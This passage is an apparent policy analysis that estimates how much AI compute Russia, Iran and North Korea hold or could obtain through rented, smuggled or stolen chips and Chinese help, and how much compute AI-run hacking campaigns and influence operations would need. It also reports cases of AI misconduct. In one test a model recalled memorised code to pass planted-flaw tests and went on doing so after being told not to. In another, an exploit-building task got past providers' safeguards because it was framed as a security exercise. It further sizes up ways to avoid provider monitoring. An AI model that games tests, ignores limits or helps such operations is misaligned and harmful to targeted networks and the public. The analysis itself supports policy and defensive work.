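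Even the high estimate is about 1% of China's computing capacity, which was around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's smuggling figures. The low estimates for Iran and North Korea assume a modest amount of university and company hardware. The high ones assume what a determined smuggling effort could have brought in, though no such effort has been proven. Neither is based on a count of chips. All the estimates exclude servers that a state rents or borrows abroad.

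| State | Low (H100-equivalents) | High (H100-equivalents) | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | 20,000 | TOP500 list and Moscow State University for the low figure; Yle's customs records and Bloomberg's report on India for the high one | Low figure fairly firm, apart from possible drone damage; high figure weak |
| Iran | 100 | 2,000 | Simorgh and an allowance for other machines; assumed spending of about $100 million | Weak; the high figure is a scenario |
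| North Korea | 10 | 500 | Consumer cards in published research; assumed spending of $25 million | Very weak; both figures are guesses |

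## Compute that is rented, smuggled, stolen or lent

Those estimates cover chips inside each country, but a state can also use chips abroad. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so they need to be close together. Inference only requires sending text to the chips and getting text back. A server that processes 8,000 tokens per second handles roughly 32 kilobytes of text per second, which even North Korea's limited internet connection could carry.

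Small amounts of compute from abroad matter a lot to a state with few chips. The low estimate for North Korea is 10 H100-equivalents, so one rented server with eight H100s would nearly double the country's compute. But an outsider usually has some record of the work or the power to stop it.

### Renting chips or buying tokens

A customer can rent chips by the hour and run any model on them, or buy tokens from a company that runs the model. The owner of rented chips knows who is paying and how busy the chips are, but has no routine reason to read the prompts. A company that sells tokens processes every prompt and can store and search them all. Rented chips therefore suit a security service better, because the service can run an open-weight model with the safeguards removed and reveal less about what it is doing.

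The price would not deter a government. Renting a hundred eight-chip servers would cost about $14 million a year at $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek used to calculate its own costs in early 2025. Buying them would cost $40 million at $400,000 each, the value Malaysian officials gave for each server they seized.

Finding a willing supplier is harder. US embargoes bar American companies from selling computing services to Iran or North Korea, and most large Western cloud companies have withdrawn from Russia or cut back there. That leaves operators in other countries. Many of these operators have Nvidia chips, but the United States has moved to restrict what they can offer.

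### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US law already required a licence to ship advanced chips to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that this requirement, which dates from 2023, also covers those companies' subsidiaries abroad. But the requirement applied to shipments, so a company that could not buy a chip could still rent somebody else's in a third country.

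*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets a licence requirement for chips used to provide remote computing power. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign entities. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, wherever the data centre is. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so sellers can't avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used. The agency also expects data centres and exporters to check who owns and controls their customers.

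The rule covers any entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It therefore applies to a Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* draws the group from the State Department's arms embargoes.

The Commerce Department's remote access rule was nevertheless aimed mainly at China. Before it came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described its purpose as stopping Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in other countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. But the dangers the rule lists include cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption and weaponised disinformation,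 all of which a mid-tier state might pursue. It also explicitly mentions running models as well as training them.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already supplied a significant volume to companies on the list have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one by then face future export restrictions. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the agency may then change the text.

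The meaning of "significant" decides how much the rule matters for inference. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 manages about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800:

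**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

That is 95 eight-chip servers. At the working rate of 1,000 tokens per second per chip, they would process about 66 billion tokens a day, enough for 60,000 to 420,000 of the 100-step agent sessions described earlier.

For training a leading model, 760 chips are very few. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, a 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would keep 760 chips busy for five months. Leading models now need far more. But 760 chips would be a large cluster for a security service that only needs to run a model it has already downloaded. The threshold is also based on arithmetic speed and not memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 despite having more memory.

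### What the rule leaves open

A data centre that supplies less than the threshold to companies on the list needs no licence under this part of the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of sites that share work and data as one system. A customer could therefore get more than the threshold in total by using unrelated suppliers. It is also less clear how the threshold applies to someone who buys tokens, since the same chips may serve thousands of other customers in the same minute.

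Another gap is that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. Iran and North Korea could not lawfully do the same, and a Russian company would have to get past sanctions checks, so this gap mostly benefits China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, because it considers them less of a threat. It will also review licence applications case by case instead of imposing an outright ban. Neither provision is likely to help a Russian or Iranian security service much, since other sanctions would still apply to it.

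Enforcement depends on what the supplier knows about its customer. A large operator with American lenders and a steady need for new Nvidia chips has good reason to check its customers carefully, because losing access to those chips would ruin it. A small operator with a few hundred chips and no plans to expand has less to lose. The agency has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, and this may persuade governments to watch such firms. But the rule is weeks old, and nobody can yet tell how strictly the United States will apply it.

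Even without the rule, a supplier who learns who the customer is can cut off rented compute in minutes, and the payment and usage records may then reach investigators. An intelligence service that depended on rented chips for a long operation would have to expect interruptions.

### Smuggled servers

Smuggled chips count toward the national total once they arrive, and the high estimate for Russia already includes some. How fast that total could grow remains uncertain.

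*A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) reported on 1 December that the reseller was offering the machines to Russian buyers and claimed to have them ready to ship. An offer is weak evidence of a sale, and a seller in this market has reason to exaggerate. But the B300 was among Nvidia's newest chips and far more advanced than any chip in Russia's known clusters. A server with eight B300s equals about 18 H100s in arithmetic speed and could probably hold a 4-bit version of Kimi K3, which is too large for eight B200s.

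The trade with China indicates what volumes are possible. Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese customs records and found a gap of more than $3 billion over two years. At $400,000 each, that would pay for about 8,000 servers. One per cent of them would be 80 servers with 640 chips in total, more than the high estimate for all of North Korea.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate a much larger flow to China, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in total and at least $11 billion worth in 2026. They note that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that stops in Malaysia is recorded by China as an import from Taiwan but by Taiwan as an export to Malaysia.

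That mismatch alone proves little, since ordinary servers shipped legally by the same route would also cause it. The price per unit is better evidence, because the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its estimate, so outsiders can't fully check it.

At 700 watts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power about two million H100-equivalents, or closer to one million if the figure includes cooling and other equipment. One per cent of that would be 10,000 to 20,000 chips, as many as Russia probably has in total. If smugglers can move chips to China on this scale, Russia's stock may be small less because of export controls themselves than because Chinese buyers are served first. Those buyers are closer to the main suppliers, better connected and able to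 pay in bulk.

The November rule should make smuggling harder in Southeast Asia. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which includes the United Arab Emirates. In Yle's investigation, Nvidia products reached Russia through five countries. Only two of them, Serbia and Finland, are now outside these requirements, and Finland enforces EU sanctions.

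Companies have reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also report that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. In the short run, this could send more servers to resellers like the one in Malaysia, because owners who can no longer rent them to Chinese companies have to find another use for them. The supply of new machines should shrink later, if the licence system works.

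The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays until at least 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Until then, blacklisting a trading company does not automatically restrict the firms it owns.

A smuggled server is at risk mainly in transit, when customs officers can seize it or a trader can reveal the shipment. Once it is running in a government building, no foreign company can read the prompts or switch it off. Repairs are then the main weakness, because the owner can't send broken parts back to Nvidia and would need spare machines or another smuggled shipment.

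### Stolen accounts and servers

An intruder who steals the login to a company's cloud account can run AI models at the company's expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024 after investigating intruders who used it to reach commercial models. It calculated that someone who used one victim's account to its limit could run up a bill of more than $46,000 a day. A second Sysdig report that September described an apparently Russian user who relied on stolen credentials to reach an American model not sold in Russia.

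The bill gives a rough idea of how much compute is involved. Claude 2, one of the models available through such accounts at the time, cost $8 per million input tokens and $24 per million output tokens. At those prices, $46,000 buys between 1.9 and 5.8 billion tokens, about what three to eight servers can process in a day. Tokens are now much cheaper. At OpenRouter's figure of $0.51 per million typical agent tokens on Claude Sonnet 5, the same bill would buy 90 billion. Most of those would be read from the cache, and processing the rest would take about 17 servers.

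A stolen account used to its limit could therefore match a small cluster, but the bill would attract attention within days, and the provider could then close the account at once. If each account lasted three days, thieves would need more than 120 a year to keep one in constant use. They can stay hidden for longer by using less compute.

Unauthorised use can also be spread over many accounts. Six Chinese developers reportedly took billions of tokens from American models for distillation. These tokens were valuable as training material but required little compute, since one eight-chip server could process ten billion tokens in about two weeks.

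Stolen servers are rarer than stolen accounts, because few victims own a machine with the roughly 400 gigabytes of fast memory that a compressed GLM-5.3 needs. An intruder is more likely to find a server that can run a small model. That could be enough for routine work during an attack, and the intruder would not have to send anything to a commercial AI company.

A stolen account hides which state is using it, but every prompt still passes through a company that monitors for misuse and has strong reasons to investigate. A security service might accept that risk for a quick job, but it would be foolish to use stolen accounts for its most sensitive operations or to plan a campaign around access that could be cut off without warning.

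### Kazakhstan

A friendly neighbour that can buy chips legally offers steadier access. Russian companies already operate in Kazakhstan, and Putin's decree lets them use data centres there. The two governments are also working together on AI.

The American rule limits this in two ways. Kazakhstan is in Country Group D:1, so exporting advanced chips there requires a US licence, including for the roughly 2,400 B300s that Freedom Holding plans to buy. A data centre would need another licence to give Russian companies more compute than the threshold, and Yandex's Kazakh subsidiary would count as Russian because of its parent. In a cluster as large as Freedom's, Russian companies could use up to about a seventh of the capacity before the operator crossed the threshold. That is still up to 760 H100-equivalents, at least a third of what Russia's known pre-war and university machines provide.

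Freedom would risk its supply of chips by helping a Russian security service. The Kazakh government also has reasons to be cautious, since it wants American technology and has generally tried to avoid secondary sanctions. Ordinary commercial use by Russian firms seems much more likely than knowing support for intelligence work. Commercial use would still help Russia indirectly, because if Yandex moved part of its business to Kazakhstan, the state could use some of the machines this freed in Russia.

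### Chinese chips and hosted models

China could supply far more compute than Kazakhstan could. It had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so lending 5,000 would take 0.25% of its stock and could nearly double Russia's.

China could spare some chips despite its own shortage, which analysts often cite as a reason to expect little help. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but that is still large by Russian standards. The world's stock of AI chips should grow by more than 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and if Nvidia supplies two-thirds of that, Huawei could supply as many as half a million. Losing 100,000 chips would noticeably reduce China's supply, but losing 5,000 would hardly affect it, and sending a few servers to Iran or North Korea would make no difference.

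Politics is the more serious obstacle. Chinese companies still want American chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China to case-by-case review in January. A Chinese company that openly supplied Russian or Iranian intelligence could lose its own licences and face sanctions. Sber's talks about Chinese chips in May ended without a clear result, which is consistent with suppliers fearing those penalties, though price or quantity may also have been the reason.

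Trade in other goods suggests that Beijing tolerates many private sales that it would not make itself. Chinese firms have sent Russia large amounts of restricted electronics, and the reseller offering B300s was Chinese. Unofficial sales of a few servers at a time seem more likely than a state loan of thousands of chips.

Hosted models require no chip shipments. A Russian or Iranian customer could buy tokens from a Chinese company, which would supply the chips. The tokens would be cheap, and the customer would avoid the engineering work of running a large model. Capacity would not be a problem at first, but DeepSeek's whole service ran on about 227 servers in early 2025, so DeepSeek would certainly have noticed a customer who needed a hundred.

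The Chinese company providing the service can read the prompts, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Russian hackers using it would in effect be telling Beijing which networks they were attacking. That exposure may be acceptable for propaganda or translation. The supplier can also refuse harmful requests, raise prices or cut the customer off.

### How much each source could add

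The table gives amounts in eight-chip servers where possible. The scale for smuggling assumes a buyer with Russia's money and contacts. Iran could probably smuggle fewer servers, and North Korea perhaps only a handful.

| Source | Scale | Reliability | Who can see the use | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Up to about 95 H100 servers per data centre below the US threshold | Good until the supplier has doubts | The supplier, and governments with power over it | Customer checks or a lower threshold |
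| Smuggled servers | Tens to a few hundred a year | Good once running, but hard to repair | Traders and customs officers on the way, then almost nobody abroad | Seizure before arrival |
| Stolen accounts | About 3 to 17 servers per account at full use | Poor, often only days | The AI company and the victim | Closing the account |
| Kazakh data centres | Up to about 95 H100 servers each below the threshold | Fairly good for ordinary business | The operator and the Kazakh government | US licence conditions or Kazakh caution |
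| Chinese chips or hosted models | Potentially hundreds of servers | Depends on Beijing | The Chinese supplier and probably Chinese intelligence | A change of policy or US pressure on the supplier |

These amounts would change Russia's position less than North Korea's. A rented cluster of 760 H100s would add about a tenth to the 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents that Russia probably has. It would add more than a third to the high estimate for Iran and more than double the high estimate for North Korea. So counting the chips inside North Korea is a poor way to estimate how much AI its hackers could use in any given month.

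## Compute needs of large cyber campaigns

Hackers who run a large campaign have to find flaws in software, turn them into exploits (programs that use a flaw to read data or take control) and then work inside each network they enter. The compute adds up like this:

**campaign compute ≈ search for flaws + exploits × compute per exploit + targets × compute per target**

Only the last part grows with the number of targets. An exploit for one version of a web browser works against everyone who runs that version, so the attacker has to develop it only once, whether the campaign has ten targets or ten thousand. The estimates below are in server-days. One server-day is about 690 million tokens, the amount an eight-chip server processes in a day.

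### Searching for flaws

A search for unknown flaws can continue indefinitely, because another pass over the same code may always find something. For a program with 10,000 source files, one 100-step agent session per file would take between 2 and 16 server-days at the rates estimated earlier, and a hundred sessions per file would take between 230 and 1,600. An attacker with a cluster of 40 servers (320 chips) would need between six days and six weeks for the longer search, while a defender with 10,000 servers could finish it in under four hours.

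Extra searching brings diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular, a company that measures how well models can hack. Each time AISI doubled the token budget, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. The defender in the earlier example has 250 times the attacker's compute, or about eight doublings. That would add about 40 points if the trend held that far, which nobody has tested.

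GLM-5.3 looks strong at finding software flaws, though part of its strength may be memory. Z.ai trained it on cyber tasks, and Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. In a different test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original code helps a model notice what a tester has changed, but it helps much less with a real flaw, which is already in the original. GLM-5.3's score on planted flaws therefore probably overstates how well it finds unknown ones.

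Defenders also tend to search for flaws first. In early 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had repaired in 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with similar cyber ability, came out in June. By then, Mozilla had probably already repaired many of the flaws that a state could have found in Firefox with GLM-5.2.

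### The Firefox and Chrome experiment

Security fixes can also help attackers, at least for a few days. Mozilla publishes its fixes in Firefox's open-source code before they reach users, and a fix shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay without human help. It aimed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each new Firefox version, the model got only the information public on the release date and up to 48 hours to work. It succeeded if it built a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox.

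GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. Z.ai had almost certainly finished training the model before Mozilla wrote these fixes, so memorization cannot explain the result. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although Ament and colleagues described it to the model as a security exercise.

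The $1,000 excludes the more than $100,000 that Ament and colleagues had already spent on experiments, including building a realistic offline copy of the target and running preliminary tests. A state would also have to do some of this work, but only once. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second flaw, which Mozilla did not yet know about. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. The next exploit may therefore cost more than $1,000, or the model may fail to build one.

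Similar attacks on Google's Chrome produced no usable exploit after about $100,000 of compute, a hundred times what the same model needed to break one version of Firefox. This shows that the price of an exploit depends heavily on the target. Ament and colleagues do not consider the failures strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

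### What $1,000 means in server time

Turning $1,000 into server time takes some guesswork because API prices are not hardware costs. EvoLink, which resells access to models, lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. If all $1,000 went to new input, it would buy about 710 million tokens, or one server-day.

Most of what an agent reads is its own history, though, and rereading that from a cache takes less compute. At AISI's estimate of $46 for 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2, $1,000 buys 2.2 billion tokens. If the server processes 13% of them afresh, which is typical for agents, the job takes about 0.4 server-days. Without caching, it would take about three server-days. At $2 per chip per hour, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for a similar time, 2.6 days.

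A Firefox exploit therefore takes roughly one server-day, though the true figure could be two or three times higher or lower. Mozilla now releases an update every week, so an attacker who wanted a new exploit for each update would need one server for about one day a week. The $100,000 of research would take around 100 server-days, or less than three days on a 40-server cluster. These figures leave out the people who design the experiments, and a state may find skilled people scarcer than server time.

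### Other tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic also measured how well GLM-5.3 builds exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 therefore needs about eight attempts for each success, which is feasible for an operator with few chips if each attempt uses little compute. CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues.

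Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) says that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of the model, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. AI agents write this French site's articles and no human checks them before publication, so the claim needs confirmation. Even if it is right, it may not contradict Epoch AI's failure on Chrome. In ExploitBench, which UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, the model starts with a known flaw in V8, the Chrome component that runs code in web pages. If Anthropic's test was similar, the model had a much easier job than attacking the whole browser from public fixes.

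GLM-5.3 did less well on attacks with many stages. Pogorelec reports that it completed, at least once each, 3 of 13 scenarios that Irregular had based on real incidents. That was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found that the earlier model was also strongest on short, self-contained tasks.

The model also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular explicitly told it not to. An intelligence service would have reason to worry about an agent that ignores limits, because it could stray beyond its target and expose the operation. Some governments may accept that risk. Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack first hit Ukrainian businesses, then spread worldwide and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

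### Working inside a network

AISI measures this part of a campaign on simulated company networks. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to reach a goal elsewhere. In "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 of the 32 steps with 100 million tokens and Kimi K3 averaged 17. The best American models averaged 28.5, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

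A small token budget makes this kind of work impossible. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens. AISI also compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time it takes a skilled person:

**tokens needed ≈ constant × (human working time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0**

An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens used by 1.6 to 2. On short cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could do reliably from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. With typical caching, 50 million tokens use only about 1% of a server's daily capacity, so a state with even one server would rarely have to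 settle for the lower limit.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network so far, is closer to the network of a well-run company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having a reviewed security design and no planted way in. AISI took five months to build it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

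| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No success in any attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Success in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Success in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. In these tests, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. In a real network, defenders who notice an intruder can shut it out and repair the weakness, so a second attempt may be much harder. AISI's older networks also impose no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker who has to avoid detection would need more time, and probably more tokens to plan each move.

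The table also shows that compute matters little until a model is good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, while its successors always did, for a few hundred dollars. Nobody can download either Astra model. If open-weight models keep trailing by about half a year, an open-weight model that can do this would arrive around mid-2027. All three states could easily afford a few hundred dollars of compute per network.

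### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The model also produced false results, including passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output.

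Anthropic gave no token count, but it did say that at the peak the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Three requests per second is a reasonable guess. If each was like the median request in the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded, it had 88,000 tokens of input, about 95% of them from the cache, and 413 tokens of output. The servers would then have had to process:

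**3 × (4,400 + 413) ≈ 14,400 tokens per second**

Two eight-chip servers could handle that. So a campaign that Anthropic considered the first of its kind probably needed no more compute at its peak than North Korea could plausibly own. The hackers depended on Anthropic's model because no open-weight model was as good at the time, and this let Anthropic read their prompts and close their accounts. With GLM-5.3, anyone who has the two servers can avoid that dependence.

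In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that private use of this kind matters more than the newest closed models. Saxe thinks that no single task holds back most state and criminal hacking, and that the bigger change would come from agents that help with every stage under human supervision. The 2025 campaign fits that description well.

### An estimate for 1,000 targets

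Suppose a state wants to work inside 1,000 networks. The low budget is 100 million tokens per target, which is AISI's limit for "The Last Ones". The high budget is 1 billion, which allows for longer and more careful operations. One recent model used up to that many tokens to rebuild existing software in an Epoch AI test, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. The cluster in the table has 320 chips in 40 eight-chip servers, and the first two time estimates assume that the servers process 13% of the tokens afresh.

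| | 100 million tokens per target | 1 billion tokens per target |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Server-days | 19 | 190 |
| Time on 40 servers | About 11 hours | About 5 days |
| Time with ten attempts per target | About 5 days | About 7 weeks |
| Time for one attempt without caching | Between 3 and 4 days | About 5 weeks |

At the low budget, working inside all 1,000 networks takes less compute than the research for the Firefox exploit. Even the worst case in the table takes less than two months. The estimate could be several times too low, because long histories reduce throughput and older chips are slower. Real networks may also need more than a billion tokens each, and AISI expects results on its simulated networks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. But a campaign of this size can usually take longer than a week.

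Each operation would take time no matter how many chips were available. At about 88,000 tokens per request, an operation that uses 100 million tokens takes around 1,100 steps. If the model writes 413 tokens at each step, at 50 tokens per second, the writing alone takes more than two and a half hours. For an operation that uses a billion tokens, it would take more than a day. The agent also has to wait for the target's systems to respond.

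The success rate of these attempts could be low. If real networks were like "The Last Ones" and a model did as well as Kimi K3, one attempt each would get a state into about 100 of the 1,000. Many real networks are easier than "The Last Ones", and many are much harder. The estimate also assumes the state already has some access to all 1,000. It could get that access with an exploit like the Firefox one or with stolen passwords, but not for every organisation it might choose.

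Reading the stolen data could take more compute than stealing it. A gigabyte of text is about 250 million tokens. If each of the 1,000 targets yielded one gigabyte, reading it all would take about 360 server-days, or nine days on the cluster. Most of the files would be of no interest, and a smaller model could first discard the obviously worthless ones. Because of this filtering, and because servers process input much faster than they generate output, the reading could go several times faster.

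People are a tighter limit than chips. If every target needed five human decisions, as in the 2025 campaign, 1,000 targets would need 5,000. Staff would also have to check the agents' findings and decide what to do with the access. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attributes the limited effect of Russian cyberattacks in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly to the labour involved, since sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Agents could do much of that work, but people would still have to choose the targets and timing of a military operation.

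A few hundred chips are therefore enough for a campaign against 1,000 networks. Russia has many times that number. Iran probably has enough for a smaller campaign, and could easily run this one if the high estimate of its chips is right. North Korea would have enough at its high estimate of 500 H100-equivalents, but its low estimate of 10 is roughly one server, which would need about three weeks to run the campaign at the low budget and six months at the high one. Even that pace might suit a service that picks its targets carefully.

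### Whether rising inference costs favour attackers

Withers argues that expensive inference could make things worse for defenders. Older automated security tools needed so little computation that a company could run them on all its systems, but the best AI tools need much more. A defender has to protect every system, while an attacker can put all its compute into a few.

Suppose a company has 5,000 systems and a thorough AI check costs $168 each, the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy. Checking every system costs $840,000, while an attacker who tries five pays $840. If the best tools become ten times as expensive, the company's bill rises to $8.4 million and the attacker's to $8,400. The company may then stop paying for full coverage, but the increase won't matter to the attacker.

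A state with few chips can concentrate them on fewer targets. If the 40-server cluster worked on five targets instead of 1,000, it could make about 425 attempts of 100 million tokens at each target every day. Few organisations could afford to test their own networks that hard. A state that can choose its targets and wait for a good opening therefore loses little from having a small cluster.

The argument works less well for widely used software. Mozilla has to find and repair a flaw in Firefox only once to protect all of the browser's roughly 200 million users. Attackers and defenders both face a fixed cost, so the advantage goes to the side with more compute and better models, which is mostly American companies and their partners. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

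Prices also weaken Withers's September 2025 argument, which requires the cost of a thorough check to rise faster than defenders can pay. GPT-6.2 Astra beat a well-designed network for less than half of what GPT-6 Astra's attack had cost, and $168 is less than a human security tester charges for a day. Most organisations could afford to run the same attack on themselves, but they would then have to repair the weaknesses this exposed, which takes staff, testing and sometimes new equipment. Hospitals and town councils often struggle with such repairs even when the fix is free.

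Ament and colleagues' experiment points to another difficulty. Each fix a vendor publishes gives attackers a few days to exploit the flaw against people who have not received the fix. Defenders who use their larger compute to find more flaws therefore create more of these openings. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster. If vendors do this, the defenders' larger compute should help defenders much more than it helps attackers. Where nobody installs updates for months, an attacker may need only a small cluster and last month's fixes.

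### Incidents so far

Cyber incidents have been flat since Anthropic released Fable 5, according to Epoch AI data that Stewart (2026) introduced in the 8 October edition of *The Epoch Brief*. This suggests that cheap models have not yet made attacks much more common. Blanco also cites Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and observed that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

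This is evidence against an immediate surge in attacks, but it is weak evidence about states. It covers only a few months, and victims often discover espionage much later, if at all. Incident counts also give a broken website the same weight as a covert theft from a defence ministry. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the hackers had used its service. If a state runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers, investigators may find the break-in without learning that a model was involved.

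## Compute needs of mass influence operations

An influence operation tries to shape what people believe while hiding who is behind it. A single post takes about a thousand tokens, compared with tens of millions for a break-in, but an operator may want a million posts a day. The estimates below use the working rate of about 690 million tokens a day for an eight-chip server and assume a model that needs as much compute to run as GLM-5.3.

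### Posts and articles

A short social media post is 50 to 100 tokens long. The model also must process its instructions, a description of the account's fake persona and usually the post it is answering, which might bring the total to 1,000 tokens.

**1,000,000 posts × 1,000 tokens ÷ 690 million tokens per server ≈ 1.5 servers**

An operator could use less compute by caching the instructions, most of which are the same for every post, and by asking for several posts in one prompt.

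Articles are longer, but an operator needs fewer of them. Rewriting a 1,000-word news story takes perhaps 4,000 tokens, including about 1,300 for the original, about 1,300 for the new version and some for instructions. Ten thousand such articles a day would take one server less than an hour and a half. If the model wrote 30,000 tokens of reasoning before each one, the job would take the server half of each day. Only articles that need original research would take much more compute, because each would need its own agent session.

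### A hundred thousand conversations

Personal conversations need more compute per person, because people expect the other side to remember what they said. In the political conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the AI's replies averaged 294 words, or about 390 tokens, and a typical conversation had six exchanges. If the person writes 50 tokens each time, one conversation adds about 2,650 tokens to the history.

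If 100,000 people each had one such conversation a day for four weeks, each history would be more than 70,000 tokens long by the end. The KV caches for all of them would take up about 160 terabytes on average, far more than the fast memory of a few servers, so the model would probably have to reread each history once a day. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, that comes to about 39,000 tokens per person on an average day, which would keep six servers busy, rising to 11 on the last day. If the model worked from a 1,000-token summary of each person instead, one server would be enough.

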